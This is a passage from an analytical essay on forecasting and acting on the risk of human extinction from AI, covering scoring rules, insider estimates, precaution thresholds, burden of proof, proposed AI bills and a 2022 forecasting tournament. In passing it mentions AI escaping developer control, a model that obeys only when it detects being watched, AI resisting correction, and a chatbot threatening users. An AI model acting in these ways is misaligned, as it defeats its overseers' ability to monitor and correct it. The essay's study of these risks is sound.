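Averaged over values of *p* between 0 and ε, this comes to ε/4. Only one question in a hundred falls in that range, so the average lead over all questions is ε²/4, or 0.000025 points. When F and G answer different questions, that lead has to be distinguished from the chance variation in two unrelated sets of results. The number of forecasts needed then grows as 1/ε⁴, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor reach a hundred million. They drop the constants, and restoring them gives about two billion.

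If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck disappears. They give identical answers to every question above 1%, so those questions add nothing to the difference between their scores. The variance of the difference per question falls to about ε²/4. Under a normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

$$N\approx\frac{1.645^2\times\varepsilon^2/4}{(\varepsilon^2/4)^2}=\frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 108{,}000$$

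A grader who suspects G of exaggerating small risks would also skip likely events. If the true probabilities are again evenly spread but all below 1%, the average lead and the variance are both about ε/4, and the grader needs 10.8/ε questions, or about 1,080. The same reasoning gives slightly lower numbers for the Brier score.

| Questions | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
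|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, all probabilities | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| Same for both, all probabilities | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same for both, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The bottom row is rough, because only about five of those thousand events would happen. But the test is feasible, since organisers could find a thousand unlikely events in banking, politics and public health. The results would show whether a forecaster generally exaggerates small risks.

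Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 comparable, independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If none of them happens, the first forecaster gave that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the second gave it almost 100%. The evidence favours the second by about 20 to 1. To test forecasts of extinction from AI this way, we would need 300 events that resemble it closely enough for the result to carry over, and those are hard to find.

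*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that may help a little, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Tetlock is part of this new effort, in which AI forecasters estimate how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which people can observe. This is the asteroid method applied to AI, but the link between small and large losses is weaker. A trading program losing a billion pounds through a bug differs in kind from a machine taking over the world. Losses in which an AI resisted correction would be much better evidence than losses of the same size from ordinary faults.

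Another way to avoid the long wait for outcomes is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI. Once a tournament has published its medians, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from those medians. Forecasts could then converge even if nobody has learned anything about the risk.

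### Which way the errors run

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. They say that people who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and then work among others who think the same, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about extinction, so people with that worry may be more likely to take up forecasting.

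These are plausible biases. Their argument about incentives, however, is wrong. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they say that an unsure forecaster will rationally report the high end of the range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range, weighted by likelihood. If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is about 1%, far above the most likely value. Reporting 1% isn't exaggeration, because the disaster happens about 1% of the time if the forecaster is right about the odds. The penalty also couldn't be applied after extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast.

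They examine only the reasons why forecasts might be too high. They say that they find the opposite reasons less persuasive and that, in any case, the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible rule about who must justify a law, but it isn't evidence that an estimate is too high. There is at least some testimony of bias in the other direction. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces a resignation post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If so, their public estimates are lower than the ones they believe.

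### What an insider's estimate is worth

Hubinger gave the best-known estimate, a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, in a reply to Coxon's post. He also wrote in the reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend) and isn't clearly on track to have one. He considers the risk from current models low. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

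Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls Hubinger's 10% estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that nobody measured or calculated anything, so readers are being asked to trust his reputation instead of a method. She lists his figure with those of other prominent people, including more than 0% from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and more than 95% from Yudkowsky. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, writes that people who hear a probability from an "alignment science lead" assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10% "not unreasonable", told the BBC in an interview quoted by Harford that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate.

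Shendruk is right to criticize the figure "more than 10%", which is more a lower limit than an estimate and fits both 11% and 90%. Some of her other points are weaker. She says that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. She also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, when he said a decade. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% over the four years to 2030.

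A hunch can still be evidence. As with Laplace's witness, its strength depends on how much more likely the person would be to express it if it were true than if it were false. People who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment, so many alignment researchers would give a high number even if the danger were small. Suppose 80% of people in Hubinger's position would say "more than 10%" if the danger were real, and 60% would if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, which raises a prior of 1% to 1.3% and a prior of 5% to 6.6%. A colleague's estimate adds less, because colleagues share the same information and arguments. A survey of thousands of AI researchers, which Shendruk quotes, also reports signs that these experts "are not accurate forecasters" on the questions it asks them.

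Hubinger's reports about Anthropic deserve more weight than his forecasts. He is in an excellent position to know whether the company has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and saying that it doesn't is awkward for his employer. He also knows what his colleagues believe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, supported him on that point in a thread quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise its value. None of this shows that the fear is correct. But a legislator can ask about a missing plan and an outsider could check, and the lack of a plan would matter even if nobody estimated p(doom).

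### Uncertainty is not safety

Some people conclude that we should stop worrying about extinction because the probability estimates are so poor. The economist Tyler Cowen came close to this in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nobody at the beginning of printing had much idea of what it would bring, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks long discussion misleads people by making them gloomier, because it is much quicker to describe how everything might be destroyed than to explain how a complicated world might hold together.

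Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, we would be radically uncertain about what the aliens would do, and nobody would find that reassuring. We could list a hundred things they might want, such as buying uranium, converting us to their religion, or killing everyone. That wouldn't make the risk of their killing everyone 1%, because the items may not be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding more.

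Alexander argues that base rates don't support Cowen's position either. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times a human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Using either base rate therefore requires an argument for choosing it over the other. Alexander's own estimate is 33%, and he asks whether Cowen's "distant possibility" means 33%, 5% or 1%.

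Alexander wins the argument about safety but leaves out some of Cowen's case. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. He also considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that the calm of recent decades is ending whatever we do about AI, so we can't preserve it by holding back. This is a real argument for going ahead, but it requires foresight that Cowen says nobody has. He also expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably and doesn't believe that international cooperation is possible, but someone agnostic about the future can't be confident of either.

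Alexander's rule that you should give a statement a probability of 50% if you know nothing about it leads to contradictions. It would give 50% each to the statements that AI will kill everyone, that it will make everyone rich without killing anyone, and that it will change very little, but at most one of these can be true. Ignorance alone therefore can't determine a probability, and Alexander's 33% comes from his judgement of the arguments, just as Hubinger's figure does.

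*0. Introduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends Cowen's agnosticism as a real disagreement about method. If close study shows that history is very complex and dependent on context, we may be worse at forecasting social change than forecasters think. In an interview excerpted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, Cowen also complains that after 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". Rather than arguments, he wants a model with stated assumptions that people can test against data. Carlsmith's chain and Davidson's calculation state their assumptions, but nobody has tested them against data. Kovarik and colleagues give a reason why a rigorous model may be out of reach whether or not the danger is real.

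### Policies that don't need the number

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument differs from Cowen's. They largely agree with Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is acceptable in principle. Their only objection is that the existing probabilities are not good enough for governments to use.

Defenders of extinction probabilities usually reply that a government which refuses to name a number still acts as if it had one, but this is true only when legislators decide by weighing costs and benefits. Suppose a law would halve the risk that AI kills 8 billion people, at a cost that legislators consider as bad as losing a million lives. If they reject the law because the cost outweighs the benefit, they are treating the risk as lower than 1 in 4,000. If they reject it because they think it wouldn't work, or that the state has no right to pass it, their votes imply nothing about the risk.

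Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction forecasts unreliable, but one of their remarks implies a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which would put a techno-optimist's figure near 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay objected that anyone who can't estimate the risk can hardly be confident about which policies would raise it. The objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor can still claim that the forecasts are unreliable, but they need separate evidence about what restrictions do to support their opposition to them.

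Critics worry about multiplying a shaky probability by an enormous loss. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, then any probability above zero makes preventing it everyone's top priority. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Finite losses can also produce striking results. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is correct for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, whatever the total risk. But the result still depends on how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, and nobody knows whether they can achieve even a thousandth of that reduction.

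Even an accurate forecast may be of little use. Harford retells a story about a large mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They hadn't thought about what form the computing would take, so they were unprepared for laptops and game consoles. A government that knew p(doom) was 10% would likewise not know whether to license developers, protect power grids or fund research.

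Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They have since listed many, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, compulsory reporting of accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and better defences against cyberattack. These are sensible whether one puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% or 20%. Several would also produce the evidence that forecasters lack. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, further measurements soon settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor hope research can similarly reduce the uncertainty about whether AI would turn on its makers.

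The difficulty comes with measures that would help if AI became superintelligent but do harm if it turned out to be an ordinary technology, or the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available, including through open releases, because this spreads power and lets more people build defences. They concede that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Licensing developers might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power in a few companies if AI turned out to be ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautious openness for now, with governments ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a government deciding on such a release has to judge how likely the dangerous case is, even if it never states a percentage.

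## The case for a lower bar when the stakes are high

How likely a danger has to be before a government acts depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly or failing to act. The American philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

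Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that settling on a probability also means deciding that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey's view fits the odds form of the maxim better, since that form doesn't include the stakes. But a government has to decide whether to act whatever the forecasters report, so for policy it matters on either view how bad a mistake would be.

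Heather Douglas, the philosopher who did most to revive Rudner's argument, applies it to institutions. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free so that it rarely convicts the innocent. Douglas thinks scientists should also consider what happens if they are wrong.

### Price and the *Challenger* launch

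Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, applies this reasoning to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI already causes. Price sees no reason not to talk about doomsday and deal with those harms too. He adds that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger as confidently as the stakes require.

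His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of the booster rockets, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. They had predicted a catastrophe of this kind six months earlier. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were scornful, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

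NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites that record as one reason people neglected the warnings. But nine safe flights were 91% likely even if the engineers were right, and only 1.09 times as likely if the managers were right. The explosion was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

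Price thinks we should want AI to be far safer than the shuttle, and suggests commercial aviation as a comparison. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because it is a rate per flight, and it isn't clear whether a limit for AI should apply to each model, each year or the whole technology. The stakes alone can't determine the limit either. Suppose we accept a 1 in 10 million risk for a plane carrying a hundred people. To keep expected deaths equally low with eight billion people at risk, we would need a limit of about 1 in 800 trillion, and nobody could show that any technology meets it. The risk we accept also depends on the benefits and on how much it would cost to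 be safer.

*Challenger* is an unusually easy case because NASA could probably have avoided most of the danger the engineers had identified just by delaying the launch until the weather was warmer. The engineers had also designed the system they were worried about, as Price acknowledges, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that worries people most.

### When a precaution pays

A simple rule includes both the stakes and the price of caution. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* what the precaution costs. On average, the precaution pays if

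$$p \times L \times r > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L \times r}$$

If a precaution costs 0.1% of the loss and halves the risk, it pays whenever the probability is above 0.1% ÷ 0.5 = 0.2%.

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can be right about belief but misleading about action. A claim with a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds, but a ratio of about 2 is enough to reach 0.2%. Fairly weak evidence can therefore justify a precaution against something that will probably never happen. The prior still matters, because someone who starts at one in a million needs a ratio of about 2,000 to reach 0.2%.

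The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of the precaution and how well it works:

| Cost, as a share of the loss | Pays above this probability if it removes all the risk | If it removes half | If it removes a tenth | If it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | Never |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | Never | Never |

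The median forecasts from the 2022 tournament were 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. Both may be badly wrong, but either is high enough to justify a precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss and halves the risk. If the precaution cut the risk by only a tenth, the experts' forecast would still justify it but the superforecasters' would not. If it cut the risk by a hundredth, neither would. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a law because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts.

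Any estimate of the harm from a precaution has to include the benefits people give up. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lose six million lives, or 0.075% of the world's population. A delay that halved the risk of extinction would be expected to save more lives than it lost if the risk was above 0.15%. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the risk would have to be above 7.5%. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on how much researchers could reduce the risk during it.

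### Threats that are too large and precautions that backfire

A rule that multiplies probabilities by losses seems easy to exploit. In a thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a trillion trillion people by magic if you refuse. You may think the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look sensible. A rule that requires you to pay could also forbid almost any new technology that someone describes as dangerous enough.

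Price calls this a reasonable point. He answers that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities they give are far from tiny. He is right that someone who takes precautions against a 5% risk isn't being mugged. But the stranger could also claim a 5% chance, so we need good reason to believe the estimate. Laplace's reply to Pascal also applies, since a liar has an incentive to exaggerate the threat.

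Tiny probabilities can also return in a way that Price doesn't discuss. The rule multiplies the loss by the amount of risk that a precaution removes, which may be very small even if the total risk is large. If the risk is 10% and a law removes a millionth of it, the law has only a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Counting future generations can also make tiny probabilities enough to justify a precaution. In the earlier example of a law that costs the equivalent of a million lives, counting ten quadrillion future lives instead of eight billion present ones lowers the threshold from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 5 billion. The case for precaution is much less vulnerable to the mugging objection when it is based only on people alive today and limited to measures with a realistic chance of working.

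Precautions can also create dangers. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *RTFB*, an essay about a proposed American AI safety bill, compares the regulator the bill would create to the US agencies that approve drugs and nuclear plants. In the commenter's view, those agencies stopped nearly all innovation in their fields. Other countries without such a regulator for AI could still build the system that people fear.

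To allow for this, we can subtract the risk *a* that the precaution adds:

$$(p \times r - a) \times L > C$$

Suppose a law would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. If it also let less careful developers take the lead, and this added 0.6 percentage points, the law would do harm even if it cost nothing. Price's principle therefore applies to precautions as well as to AI, because a small chance that a law makes extinction more likely also deserves attention. But anyone who opposes a law for this reason needs evidence that it would backfire, just as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

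The argument for a low bar is most convincing for measures that require little sacrifice. "Taking a risk seriously" can mean paying people to study it or prohibiting a technology, which is a much greater sacrifice. Price himself asks for little more than a research community that works on both immediate and long-term risks.

### Who has to prove what

When nobody can establish the numbers, a decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Price thinks it falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly worrying about it.

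*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to turn this into regulation. Regulators would set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of disaster, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper suggests 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for AI escaping human control. It points out that the nuclear industry already works this way, since reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

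Developers would have to provide evidence about how a model behaves, how it works inside and how they trained it. In one proposed test, a developer receives two models that give identical answers. One follows instructions, and the other follows them only when there are signs that someone is watching. The developer must tell them apart by examining how they work inside. Wasil and colleagues admitted in 2024 that research on the inner workings of AI had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

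Nuclear engineers understand how reactors fail and can calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. AI developers have no comparable theory, so they would need about 300,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Nobody can run realistic trials of a superintelligence escaping control. If regulators enforced that limit today, they would in effect ban any system they thought capable of escaping. Some supporters of the limit would welcome a ban, but they should then defend it as a ban and account for the benefits it would give up.

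A less demanding version requires better evidence but sets no limit. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the burden of proof should be "sharply asymmetric and precautionary", and that claims of safety need stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible a failure would be. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy because AI has no comparable record of failures. He proposes that researchers document their claims well enough for outsiders to check them. In a pilot review of ten papers on making AI safe, he found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that such checks are uncommon.

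Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Douglas's courtroom example supports their view as much as her emergency room example supports Price's. The state should bear the burden if blocking an AI model is like convicting a defendant, but the model's maker should bear it if blocking the model is like refusing to approve a drug. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers the comparison to a conviction. In a comment that Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reproduces, he called the proposed safety bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would require people to get official permission before publishing.

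The fear of arbitrary restrictions became more credible in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its newest models (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, 2026). The order used export control law in an unprecedented way. Anthropic responded by blocking access for everyone, and the Cato Institute complained that the government had in effect shut down major AI models without a public explanation.

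Four months later, *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove all this to a federal court.

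Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators the bill requires. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Judges would therefore have to weigh the harm from a false alarm but not from a missed disaster, which is the reverse of what Price recommends.

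The word "imminent" causes a further problem. The draft sets a high bar for how soon the harm must come but a low bar for its size, since 50 deaths is very few compared with extinction. It applies the same test to an accident that would kill 60 people and to one that would kill everyone, although under the decision rule the government would need much weaker evidence in the second case. A court may also be able to recognise an imminent attack with a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to show that a model is about to escape control.

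Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved after what happened in June. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told *Politico* the draft bill contained "sensible policies". Hashim also praises its rules on company security and on AI that escapes containment or automates AI research. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. A court could keep its role under a lower standard of proof. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an order could stop a model for 45 days. A halt that short is far less burdensome than a permanent ban, so it should require less evidence.

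### The evidence dilemma

Governments may have to make decisions about AI risks before good evidence exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report, which was guided by experts nominated by more than 30 countries, describes the dilemma but doesn't recommend particular policies.

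Advocates of a lower bar give several reasons why the evidence comes late. AI improves from month to month, while major laws take years. Researchers can't reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and few outsiders can afford to build a comparable model to study.

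In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the danger was real, but adding safeguards was much less burdensome than withholding the models, so a modest probability of harm was enough to justify them.

Politicians have often asked for more evidence than that. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

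Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a demand for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies decide what to disclose, and when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used against them in court. If developers have reasons not to record problems, a lack of recorded problems is only weak evidence of safety.

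Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to keep records. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone limits on AI itself, though not always a decisive one. But they think ignorance is a reason to adopt rules about records and reporting at once. They list fifteen measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States had adopted one.

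Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. These examples show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real and left out the false alarms that a demand for evidence helped to expose. Also, when a cancer doctor urged Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence", there was already strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas the evidence for extinction from AI is still indirect. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

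The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, which is consistent with the decision rule because those policies are the most burdensome. In 2025 they also urged governments to help produce evidence by encouraging pre-release testing, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, and protecting outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also favours developer reporting that generates evidence.

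Some opponents set the bar high even for disclosure. A leaked draft of a Trump executive order, described in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismisses a Californian disclosure law as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. This applies the extraordinary-claims maxim where it fits worst, because one purpose of disclosure is to find out whether the suspicion is justified. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, finds that bills mirroring existing industry practice nevertheless became law, while the strictest failed.

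Better evidence can be worth a lot. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and a strict law would halve the risk but cost 1% of the loss a catastrophe would cause. The average risk is about 5%, so the law is worth passing now, with an expected net benefit of about 1.5% of the loss. If the government could first learn which figure is right, it would pass the law only if the risk were 10%, and the expected net benefit would rise to 2%. The information would therefore be worth almost half the cost of the law.

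That calculation assumes that the government will learn how large the risk is while there is still time to reduce it. If AI develops faster than researchers can study it, a government that requires only reports may learn that the risk was 10% when it is too late to halve it. It could make such a delay less likely by deciding in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules, so that it doesn't have to debate the standard of evidence again with each report.

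## What forecasting tournaments and graded predictions have shown

Nobody can grade a forecast of human extinction, but people who disagree about extinction may also disagree about events that come much sooner. If one side forecast those events better, we would have some reason to trust its view of extinction. A few months before the first large test of this idea, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock described its main difficulties in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the long-run outcome.

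### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. The organisers asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000.

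Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate short-range forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about the years after 2030, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

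| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Their median for 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but both probabilities are so small that human survival until then would favour the superforecasters' forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002.

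The two groups had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially changed the other's views.

The format may have been partly to blame. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for feedback from anonymous teammates. A commenter also notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, who didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Some of his colleagues dismissed recent progress as hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at it.

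The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 3% median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

Karger and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as another reason why nobody changed their mind. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, as we would expect if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. But someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the years before that, so the pattern doesn't show bias.

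The way people express a probability can also change it enormously. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

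Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of that gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who responded, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

People could give a low estimate and still think the danger was important. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

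### Predicting other people's answers

Since the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. If the superforecasters' median turned out to be 0.4%, someone who had predicted 0.5% scored better than someone who had predicted 5%, whatever they believed about AI. The hope is that careful people who study the same evidence will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to work out the truth.

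The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of the risk. Among superforecasters, the top fifth had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Hadshar says there is evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make better short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether they also make better forecasts about 2100.

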